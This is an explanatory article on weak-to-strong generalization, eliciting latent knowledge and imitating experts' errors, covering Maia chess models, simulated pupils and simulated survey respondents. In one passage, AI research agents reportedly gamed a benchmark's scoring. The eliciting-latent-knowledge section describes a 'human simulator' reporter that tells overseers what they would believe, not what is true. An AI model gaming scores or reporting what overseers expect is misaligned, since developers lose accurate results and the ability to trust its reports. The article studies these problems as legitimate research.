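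2. The supervisor labels new examples, getting some wrong, and the team fine-tunes a larger model, the *student*, on those labels.
3. For comparison, the team fine-tunes another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the *ceiling*.

*Weak-to-strong generalization* means that the student does better than its supervisor. The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

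PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The PGR is 0 if the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it reaches its ceiling, which is how well it would do without the supervisor's errors. In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, which named 56.6% of pictures correctly. The student, which used a newer network called DINO, reached 64.2%, and its ceiling was 74.9%. It therefore gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 41.5%. A higher PGR doesn't necessarily mean a better student. A smaller version of DINO had a PGR of 57.8% but named only 60.7% of the pictures correctly. Its ceiling was lower, so it had a smaller gap to recover.

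Most of the tests used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Nearly all the students beat their supervisors, but the margins varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
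| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size |
| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The language tasks may have been unusually favourable. On many of them, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correct examples in a prompt as they did after fine-tuning, so they had little to learn from the labels. The students recovered least when predicting preferences, which is closer to what developers need when they train chatbots.

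### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student whenever it disagrees with a label, even if the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, regardless of the label.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the supervisor's label is "no" but the student gives "yes" a probability p above one half. Ordinary training minimises −log(1 − p), which pushes p towards zero. Now give the label a quarter of the weight and the student's own answer three-quarters. The loss becomes

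−0.25 log(1 − p) − 0.75 log p,

which is lowest at p = 0.75. The student can therefore go on disagreeing.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse, which is unsurprising, since the term reinforces a student's wrong answers as well as its right ones. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several changes to the method and found possible signs of consistent improvement only with a confidence term of this kind.

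### Which mistakes the students copied

Without the confidence term, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time. Even if the student agrees with every correct label, the other ten percentage points of agreement must be on wrong labels, so the student shares at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence term reduced agreement mainly by reducing these shared mistakes.

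Larger students shared fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn those mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued, even before it had seen all the supervisor's labels once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

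The team also compared supervisors that were equally accurate but made different kinds of error. For this it used simple linear classifiers on a set of science questions:

- One supervisor used some of the same features as the student, so the student could reproduce all its answers. The student hardly improved on it.
- For another set of labels, the team flipped correct answers at random until the accuracy was the same. The student did much better than these labels.
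- In a mixture, the team added random errors to a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In the most extreme test, the team wrote the supervisor's verdict into each question, which made copying trivial for a language model. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term. The students had the same prior knowledge as before, but it was almost useless once repeating the supervisor was easier to learn.

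### Why human errors may be easier to copy

Human errors could be closer to that last case than to the errors of a small model. Language models learn to predict what people write, mistakes included, but their developers don't normally train them to predict smaller models. Burns and colleagues warn that a future model might therefore easily imitate its human supervisor, and that their results may be too optimistic. Human errors are also likely to be systematic, which makes them harder for a learner to avoid copying. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) points out that errors in weak supervision tend to come from faulty reasoning or social bias.

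The students may also have benefited from human text that already contained good answers to the test questions. A system meant to exceed all human experts would have no such text to learn from. The image experiment avoids this problem because DINO's pretraining used no labels, and the student still beat AlexNet. A firm copying its accounts clerk would benefit from such text, because many people who know more than she does have written about fraud. Burns and colleagues propose a more realistic test in which children of about eight or nine supervise today's strongest models.

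### Later explanations and failures

Several later papers try to explain when a student will beat its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on an inequality from earlier work:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε).

The *misfit* measures how far the student's answers differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that depends on the circumstances. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.10 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.22. With the same misfit, the inequality guarantees no improvement if ε is 0.10 or more. Disagreement with the supervisor therefore helps only when it comes from something other than the student's own mistakes.

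Prior knowledge is one reason a student can usefully disagree with its teacher. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and get the hard ones from its own pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) concludes from theory and from hundreds of language-model checkpoints that weak-to-strong generalization requires pretraining and appears abruptly as pretraining proceeds. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, such as stronger constraints on the student, or stopping its training before it has fully absorbed the teacher's errors.

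A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with only 70%, and suggests that this is possible because the two know different things. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another, because each student filters out different errors. By this reasoning, a clerk who makes random errors on 20% of invoices could be a better teacher than a colleague whose consistent bias affects 10%.

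*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) tested four training methods on two sets of human preferences about chatbot replies, looking for cases where the strong model was confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots. Variance in the strong model's confidence could serve as an early warning of such errors. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers weak models with systematic biases, such as those tied to demographic groups, and proposes retraining the strong model on the examples it is most confident about. That could remove a bias the strong model has only partly learned, but would strengthen one it has learned with confidence.

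Good results on a single benchmark may not carry over. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days on four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 with a pair of small open models. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then raised it to 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. In a technical post, Anthropic acknowledges that the agents also gamed the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production".

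### Reporting what is true or what a person would say

A student model can contain information that its answers don't reflect. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on weak labels for a selection of the language tasks, then trained a linear classifier to read the correct answers from the models' internal activity. The classifier was right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the students' own answers. The same kind of classifier was right only 72% of the time on models without the fine-tuning, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model.

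Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center, had already described an extreme version of this gap in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. But a thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the camera's view correctly, the predictor has to take account of the picture. It "knows" about the theft in the sense that the theft plays a part in the computation behind its correct forecast.

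The designers therefore add a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on answers from people who have seen the video and the list of actions. This training could produce two very different reporters. A *direct translator* translates the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

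| What happens | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | There | There | There |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a convincing picture | There | Gone | There |

Training can't separate the two reporters in the first two rows, because both match the person's answer and so have the same loss. In the third row the direct translator answers correctly, but training penalises it for disagreeing with the label. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and get 20 wrong. The direct translator matches 9,980 of their answers, and the human simulator matches all 10,000. More answers from the same people would only widen the difference. If the people make no mistakes in training, the two reporters tie, and which one results depends on which is easier for the training process to find.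 The designers might then not learn which one they have until a thief fools the camera.

### Proposed remedies

One group of remedies is meant to produce better labels. A trusted person could plan a trick with the camera and then label the result, knowing what really happened. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. However, the reporter could learn to simulate a viewer who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would then still miss tricks that no person could understand. AI assistants might help people understand more, but Christiano and colleagues think this could take far more computation than training the predictor did.

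Another approach is to keep the labels and penalise some feature of the human simulator:

| Penalty | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary | If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, the dictionary could be longer than the model of a person |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Simulating a person may still be quicker than translating from a huge predictor |
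| Inconsistency between cases | The simulator may report one theft and miss a nearly identical one that is harder to see | The reporter could learn to make its false answers consistent |
| Answers that vary too little | The simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same | The reporter could choose at random among the events that fit the video |

The last of these comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later review of outside proposals. Complexity is an especially doubtful guide for language models, because a predictor trained on human text probably already contains a good model of people, which the reporter could reuse.

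Christiano and colleagues think errors in the labels are easier to manage than the tie between the two reporters. They suggest penalising an answer only if a person is sure that an alternative is better, training a second model to point out how the person might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the result. These measures reduce errors in the labels, but they can't produce a direct translator unless something else in the training already favours one. They also require very careful labelling. If the direct translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000, and the 20 errors in the example above would be far too many. Christiano and colleagues mention that others see these errors as the main obstacle.

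They reject a remedy as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it would fail, but this doesn't show that the failure is likely. The larger students tended not to copy their supervisors' mistakes, which is some evidence that training often teaches the task before it teaches the mistakes, although those mistakes were probably harder to predict than a person's. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for even the worst case at perhaps 50%.

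### Doing without the expert's labels

If a model already knows the answers, the designer may need fewer labels from the expert. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses the importance of checking whether the strong model knows an answer before trying to improve the weak supervision. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. This worked significantly better than human supervision for guessing an author's gender from a piece of writing, a task language models do much better than people. The paper also uses this method to train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, and the assistant performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision.

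The method still depends on people, because the model uses what it learned in pretraining to determine which labels belong together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) therefore describes the whole process as semi-supervised. The method can avoid one clerk's errors, but it may not avoid misconceptions that many people share, like those in TruthfulQA, because these may be as consistent as the truth.

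Prior knowledge is also less helpful when the aim is to recover one person's intended procedure. Even extensive knowledge of fraud and of how shops usually handle refunds can't reveal whether a particular shop has a Friday exception, and it could lead a model to override a real one.

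## Uses that need the expert's errors

Suppose a firm is testing a warning that appears when a clerk tries to pay a large invoice from a new supplier. It gives 1,000 such invoices to a copy of its accounts clerk, who holds 95% of them, queries 3% by phone and pays 2%, usually by accident. If the copy always takes her most likely action, it will hold all 1,000 and the warning will never appear. This clean-up effect would improve a copy that does the clerk's work, but it makes the copy useless for this test. If the copy instead samples from her policy, it will try to pay about 20, and the firm can check whether the warning catches them.

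Chess players who want a beatable opponent also need a copy that repeats the errors of the person it imitates and does no better than that person. So do trainee teachers who need a pupil to practise on, and psychologists who want to try out an experiment cheaply.

### What counts as a match

A copy can make as many errors as a person without making the same ones. Suppose a pupil and a program each get 70% of a set of true-or-false questions right. If their errors fall on the same questions, they agree on every question. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on only 58% of the questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and a teacher can learn nothing from the program's errors about what this pupil finds hard.

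Counting agreements case by case solves that problem but has its own weakness. Suppose a chess player often reaches a certain kind of position, where she plays the best move 60% of the time and each of four different blunders 10% of the time.

| Program | Matches her move | Blunders |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that always plays her most likely move | 60% | Never |
| A copy that samples from her policy | 40% | 40% of the time, as she does |
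| A perfect chess engine that has never seen her play | 60% | Never |

The sampling copy is the most realistic opponent, yet it matches the fewest of the player's moves, because the two seldom make the same blunder at the same moment. The engine matches many moves only because the moves people play most often are good ones. A designer who needs realistic errors therefore has to check how often and where the copy errs, as well as how many actions it matches.

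### Chess programs that play like people

Chess programs have been better than any human player since about 2005, which makes them poor opponents for people. Chess websites usually weaken them by limiting how many moves ahead they search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tests whether this makes them play like weaker human players, and introduces Maia, a program that learns from human games instead.

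Maia is a set of nine neural networks trained only to predict the next human move in chess. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900. The test used 10,000 other games from each band and excluded opening moves and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

Stockfish, at various search depths, matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Leela, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. The Maia networks matched between 46% and 52.9%, and each did best on players rated close to the players whose games it had learned from.

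Limiting a chess engine's search makes it lose more games, but the mistakes it then makes are not the ones that weak players make. Every version of Stockfish matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, and the strongest versions were the best at predicting players of almost every level. One version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Letting Maia search ahead, which normally makes a chess program stronger, lowered its match with human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

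*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. The table shows the share of human moves that each program matched.

| Program | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (deepest search tested) | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| Leela (best version) | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% | 44.5% |
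| Maia 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 51.4% |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% | 51.3% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% | 53.3% |

A gain of two points is larger than it seems because the ceiling is far below 100%. Even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. About a quarter of the gain came from extra training data and the rest from the new design.

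Maia-2 usually gave a higher probability than Maia 1900 to the moves people actually played, and its lead was larger on blunders and errors than on the best moves. Tang and colleagues call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's expected score by at least ten percentage points, and an error if it lowers it by five to ten. All the programs still predicted bad moves less well than good ones. This is consistent with some blunders being habits that a copy can learn and others being unpredictable slips.

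The single network, Maia-2, also gives a more believable picture of how people improve. The nine original networks might predict that players at one level would handle a position well, players at the next would blunder, and players at the level above that would be fine again. The probability they gave the correct move rose steadily with rating in only 1% of positions, compared with 27% for Maia-2. A coaching program could use Maia-2's predictions to guess which mistake a player is about to stop making, though in most positions the probability still doesn't rise steadily.

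*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) compares Maia with Allie, a later program that also models how long players think and when they resign.

### Whether a weak copy lacks the knowledge

When Maia-2 plays as a beginner, it sometimes leaves its queen where the opponent can take it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether the model's internal activity contains no sign of the threat in these cases, or represents the threat without this affecting the move.

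The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting, finds the best move at some higher setting, and plays it at every setting above that. For each position, only the rating changes, while the network stays the same. They then wrote exact definitions of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, and trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the network's internal activity.

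The classifiers were about 96% accurate. For a typical concept, their accuracy varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across rating settings, and classifiers trained at one setting also worked at the others. The signs of the threat were therefore just as easy to find when Maia-2 was about to make a move that failed to address it.

This alone doesn't show that the network could have used the information to choose better moves. To test this, the team retrained only the output layer, which converts the internal activity into a choice of move and holds 8.2% of the network's parameters. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using the best moves as targets. On new positions, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Everything before the output layer was unchanged, so the internal activity at those ratings must already have contained most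 of the information needed to choose a good move.

Layers trained only on activity from the highest setting still found 80.0% of the best moves at the lowest setting, which suggests that the new layers had not simply fitted the low-rated activity they were trained on. They also didn't improve play in general, since a layer trained for one concept mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts. In a different test, the team left the output layer unchanged and amplified internal features linked to the relevant concept. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it to only 16.3%.

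This is good evidence that Maia-2 contains the information but doesn't use it, at least for these concepts. The result is less surprising given the network's design, because an early stage extracts features of the board before the rating has any influence, which builds in some of the stability. All 172 concepts can also be determined from the current board, so the experiment didn't test planning several moves ahead, which may account for much of the difference between strong and weak players. Jiao and colleagues add that their results don't show where in the network Maia-2 normally makes the adjustment.

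None of this matters for a sparring partner as long as its moves are right, but it does for a simulated pupil. A real beginner who overlooks threats may need several lessons, but a copy that has detected them all along could improve after one hint, and a teacher who practised on it would learn to expect too much of hints. Jiao and colleagues similarly conclude that beginner-like mistakes alone can't establish that a simulation reflects what a student knows.

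### Finding a pupil's faulty rule

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, tried to explain why pupils make mistakes in arithmetic, not just identify them. Their system, BUGGY, broke subtraction into small steps and treated a pupil's systematic error, or "bug", as a small change to the correct procedure. Researchers could then infer a faulty rule from a set of wrong answers and use it to predict the pupil's next wrong answer.

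Suppose a pupil works out 561 − 526 and gets 45. The correct answer is 35. She may have borrowed a ten for the units column, giving 11 − 6 = 5, but forgotten to reduce the tens column from 6 to 5, so that she wrote 6 − 2 = 4. Or she may never borrow, and always take the smaller digit from the larger. That gives 6 − 1 = 5 in the units column and 6 − 2 = 4 in the tens, which is also 45. The two rules agree whenever the digits in a column that needs borrowing differ by exactly five. Another problem separates them:

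| Problem | Correct answer | Borrows without reducing the next column | Takes the smaller digit from the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 561 − 526 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 408 − 384 | 24 | 124 | 184 |

She may also know the correct method and have forgotten a step just this once. A longer test can check for this. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, includes an invented learner who answers eight subtraction problems and gets only two right, the two that need no borrowing. If six careless slips fell at random among the eight problems, they would land on exactly the six that need borrowing only once in 28 times. The rule of taking the smaller digit from the larger also reproduces every answer, which carelessness would not.

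Diagnosing a pupil's subtraction errors is easier than deciding what the refund clerk means to do on Fridays. Everyone agrees on what correct subtraction is, so any departure from it is an error, and a diagnostic program only has to find how the pupil's procedure differs from the correct one.

Real pupils' errors are also less tidy than those of invented pupils. Brown and VanLehn report that BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, analysed the work of thousands of students and produced an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* calls the variety of bugs surprisingly large. However, Orey and Burton's *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992) reports that such programs could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Even when a faulty rule fits a pupil's answers, the pupil may not have used it. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026),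 which proposes asking a further question when one answer fits several faulty rules, cautions that such methods alone don't establish how a student reasoned.

### Simulated pupils who know too much

Language models can solve many school problems, but they are worse at reproducing a particular pupil's mistakes. Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MalruleLib*, turned 101 faulty rules from research on mathematics teaching into programs that generate a pupil's wrong answers. In one example, a pupil thinks that √(a² + b²) equals a + b, and so works out √(8² + 25) as 8 + 5 = 13. The model then has to predict her answer when she is asked how far someone is from the start after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The correct answer is about 8.5, but her rule gives 11.

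The table gives average scores for nine openly available models.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% |
| Predict the pupil's answer to the same type of problem, from one wrong answer | 56.1% |
| Predict her answer to a different type of problem | 40.5% |
| The same, after also seeing her working | 46.5% |
| Apply a faulty rule described in words | 32.3% |

Oddly, models did worst when told the rule outright. Chen and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "distribute the square root" doesn't specify exactly where the mistake goes, while a worked example shows it. They also point out that training encourages models to correct misconceptions and gives them far fewer examples of someone consistently using a wrong method. The smallest models pull the last figure down. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.7%, while the best model scored 53.9%, and none of the nine tested was among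 the strongest models of 2026. The simulated pupil was also more consistent than a child, since a program applied her rule every time.

A language model that simulates a pupil in conversation must also avoid showing knowledge the pupil lacks. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studies models that play children so that teachers can practise. Each simulated child has a profile of what they know and which misconceptions they hold, and the model is supposed to keep to it. In a lesson on subtraction, for instance, the child should not know how to borrow.

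The team examined 130 conversations in which human reviewers had found the model breaking its profile. Lapses involving knowledge or methods that the child should not have had made up 67% of the total in the subtraction lesson, 55% in a science lesson and 37% in an addition lesson. Sometimes the model instead recognised its own misconception, or learned from the teacher when it was meant to stay confused. Because the team chose only conversations that contained lapses, these figures don't show how common lapses are.

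Xu and colleagues then replayed the moments at which a simulated child had known too much. When they gave GPT-5.3-chat only the teacher's question, it broke the subtraction profile again in 61.7% of trials. When they included the earlier conversation, it did so in 70% to 90%, depending on how they presented that conversation. In the science lesson, the rate rose from 21.6% to between 33% and 47%. A test of single questions would therefore make the simulation look more faithful than it is in use. The original lapses came from this same model, so the trials concentrate on its known weak points.

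More capable models generally did better, but making GPT-5.5 reason for longer did not help it stay in character. With the conversation included, it broke character slightly more often. Maia-2 learned its mistakes from people who had made them, while these models were told to suppress what they knew. Chen and colleagues suggest training simulated pupils on worked examples of faulty methods, which would be closer to how Maia-2 learned.

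### Practising with a copy of the partner

A program that will work alongside people can train with a copy of them as its partner. Many game-playing programs learn by playing against themselves, so they choose moves that suit partners who play as they do. This does little harm in a competitive game, where an opponent's mistake only helps the program, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the program would get 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative game, it chooses an option that would bring 8 points with a perfect partner, but gets 1 when the partner errs.

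The researchers tested the idea in a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, split the recordings into two sets, and trained a behavioural clone on each set. They used one clone as a reinforcement learning agent's partner in training, and the other as a stand-in for a person in testing.

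Agents trained with copies of themselves did extremely well together. Their scores fell drastically when they played with the stand-in for a person, and they struggled to match a plain clone in the same role. The agent that had practised with a clone did much better with the stand-in. It also did better with real people in most of the kitchens, but by a smaller margin, and the difference was statistically significant in only some of them.

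The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other, until the team made them take a random action when stuck. They were also much worse at predicting real people than at predicting the stand-in. Despite these flaws, practising with them helped the agent, and Carroll and colleagues think this is because it learned to adapt to its partner's actions. A planning program that relied more directly on a clone's predictions could do badly when those were wrong.

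In this experiment, the training partner makes the human errors. The agent that serves the soup learns the best way to cook with someone who makes them, without copying anyone itself. Researchers still use simulated people to test such agents, for instance in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026).

A departure from the highest-scoring play can reflect a preference rather than an error. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained with an earlier method added onions to the pot anyway, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing. Training with a copy of the average player would not have prepared the agent for this player.

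Knowing a partner's weaknesses can matter more than knowing the best move. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) paired Maia, standing in for the human, with a version of Leela of roughly equal strength. When the two disagreed about a move, a manager chose between their suggestions. Counting a draw as half a win, Maia alone scored 40% against a fixed opponent and Leela alone scored 35%. The team scored 48% with Stockfish as manager, and only 50% when Stockfish searched much more deeply. It scored 54% with a manager trained on the results of the team's own games, though this manager had no built-in chess knowledge and wasn't given the suggested moves.

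A likely reason is that Stockfish evaluates a move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. A brilliant move is a bad choice if the next player can't follow it up. The trained manager lost its advantage over Stockfish when Leela was clearly the stronger partner, so the result may hold only for well-matched teams.

### Simulated people in research

Psychologists would like to try out experiments on simulated people before paying real ones. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their colleagues presented a prominent attempt at this, a language model called Centaur, in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned an open Llama model on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing psychological models did.

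Critics doubt that Centaur's success at predicting people's choices makes it a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, pointed out that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test in which people usually manage about seven. A copy can learn what people choose in familiar kinds of experiment without acquiring the limits, such as a small short-term memory, that shape what they do elsewhere. This criticism may not matter much to a researcher who only wants to predict choices in experiments like those in the training data, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know the limits of people's abilities.

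Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai found a related problem in 2023, which they called *hyper-accuracy distortion*. They asked language models to play many different people answering general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminium. Several of the more advanced models gave far more accurate answers than any ordinary group of people would give.

Simulated people who make fewer errors than real people can spoil a study without anyone noticing. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the average of 1,000 people's guesses comes close to the truth. If every simulated person answers correctly, the average will be perfect, but the researcher will have learned nothing about crowds. Similarly, a survey of the models in Koopman and Zuccon's experiment, which accepted far fewer psychological myths than people do, would badly underestimate how many people believe those myths.

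A simulation can match the public's average answer while leaving out people's errors. If half the public overestimates a quantity by 20% and half underestimates it by 20%, a simulation in which everyone is exactly right has the same average but gets every person's answer wrong. A fair test compares the spread of answers and the share of people who make each mistake.

### Using a copy to find the expert's errors

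A copy that keeps the expert's errors can also help expose them, as Collier showed when he changed two entries on a form at St George's. A firm could do the same with a copy of the accounts clerk who holds 90% of large invoices from new suppliers and 10% of those from established ones. It would take 1,000 invoices from established suppliers, change only the supplier's status from "established" to "new", and see how the copy's probabilities change.

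This works only if the copy is faithful. If it outputs the clerk's probabilities, changing the supplier raises the chance of a hold by 80 percentage points, which is the true size of her habit. If it outputs only her most likely action, the hold rate goes from 0% to 100%, which exaggerates the habit. Neither result proves that the habit is a mistake, because that depends on the true rate of fraud.

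In chess, a strong engine can provide the standard for identifying errors. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish to mark the blunders in human games, then trained a network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder. One version used only the board position, and another also used information such as the players' ratings and remaining clock time. The network did significantly better than the methods they compared it with. It also did better at identifying positions where a large share of the hundreds of players who had faced them went wrong. A coach could use such predictions to choose positions for a pupil to practise.

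Copies add errors of their own, so a pattern in the copy needs checking against the expert's own decisions. If the clerk's copy holds every invoice in a foreign currency, but the log shows that she held only 12% of them, the firm should retrain the copy before raising the pattern with her.

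## Whether a system that does the expert's job should copy the errors

A firm that only wants its invoices handled has no obvious use for its clerk's errors. The case for leaving them out rests on four premises:

1. The system's job is to serve the expert's goal.
2. The expert's errors fall short of that goal.
3. The designer can tell which actions are errors.
4. Correcting them does no more harm than leaving them in.

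All four hold for many slips. When the accounts clerk pays an invoice she meant to hold and then rings the bank to stop the payment, she shows that the payment was a mistake, and the firm gains nothing from a copy that repeats it. Her habits are harder to judge, as is the work of experts whose jobs the designer understands less well.

### When people want the expert's own judgement

Suppose a shareholder asks a system to vote on her behalf at company meetings. She always votes against directors who have served for more than ten years, although they have made this company more money than its other directors. A system that voted for them would probably make her richer, but it would no longer be casting her vote. Similarly, readers who follow a film critic for her taste want her judgement, even if someone else's would be better, and two companies that have agreed to accept a particular arbitrator's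 decision want that arbitrator's judgement.

A system with this kind of job should keep the mistakes that the expert would stand by, but it has no reason to keep her slips. If the shareholder ticks the wrong box once in fifty votes, she will want the system to vote as she meant to. The case is harder if she seems inconsistent, for example if she approves 60% of pay proposals and nothing in the record explains which ones. As with the clerk whose colleagues warned her about fraud by telephone, what looks like guesswork may rest on reasons that the record leaves out. The system should therefore ask the shareholder before it starts approving every proposal.

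An expert's right to decide also has limits. St George's employed its assessors to use their judgement, but the law didn't allow them to mark down applicants for their race, so they had no such right to pass on to a program. The accounts clerk's case is simpler, because her firm hired her to protect its money and has no interest in preserving her opinion of new suppliers.

### Steps that only look useless

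An action can look like an error because the observer doesn't know what it is for. Hospitals introduced barcode scanners so that nurses would scan a patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose. In 2008 Ross Koppel and his colleagues described 15 kinds of *workaround*, or unofficial ways past an obstacle in the procedure. Some nurses, for instance, kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on trolleys or doorframes and scanned those instead. The researchers found 31 causes of workarounds, including wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, smudged labels and failing batteries. An observer who didn't know about these problems might think the nurses were lazy.

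A system that required nurses to scan the wristband would leave some patients waiting for their medicine, so the nurses had a good reason to depart from the procedure. But copying their workaround would still be dangerous, because scanning a barcode on a doorframe doesn't confirm who is in the bed. Koppel's team warned that workarounds could lead to wrong medicines and wrong doses. The best remedy is probably a tougher wristband, which nobody would think of if the system just copied the workaround or deleted it.

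Psychologists call the copying of steps that seem to do nothing *overimitation*. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) reports an experiment in which a demonstrator showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. She first pushed a tool into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out the reward. Learners could see that the first step achieved nothing when the box was clear, but not when it was opaque. The table gives the median share of tool insertions that went into the top hole.

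| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who had the opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees who had the clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children who had the opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children who had the clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't see inside the box and dropped it when they could. Those that started with the clear box mostly kept leaving the step out when they could no longer see inside. The children copied it in both conditions, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and then left the room.

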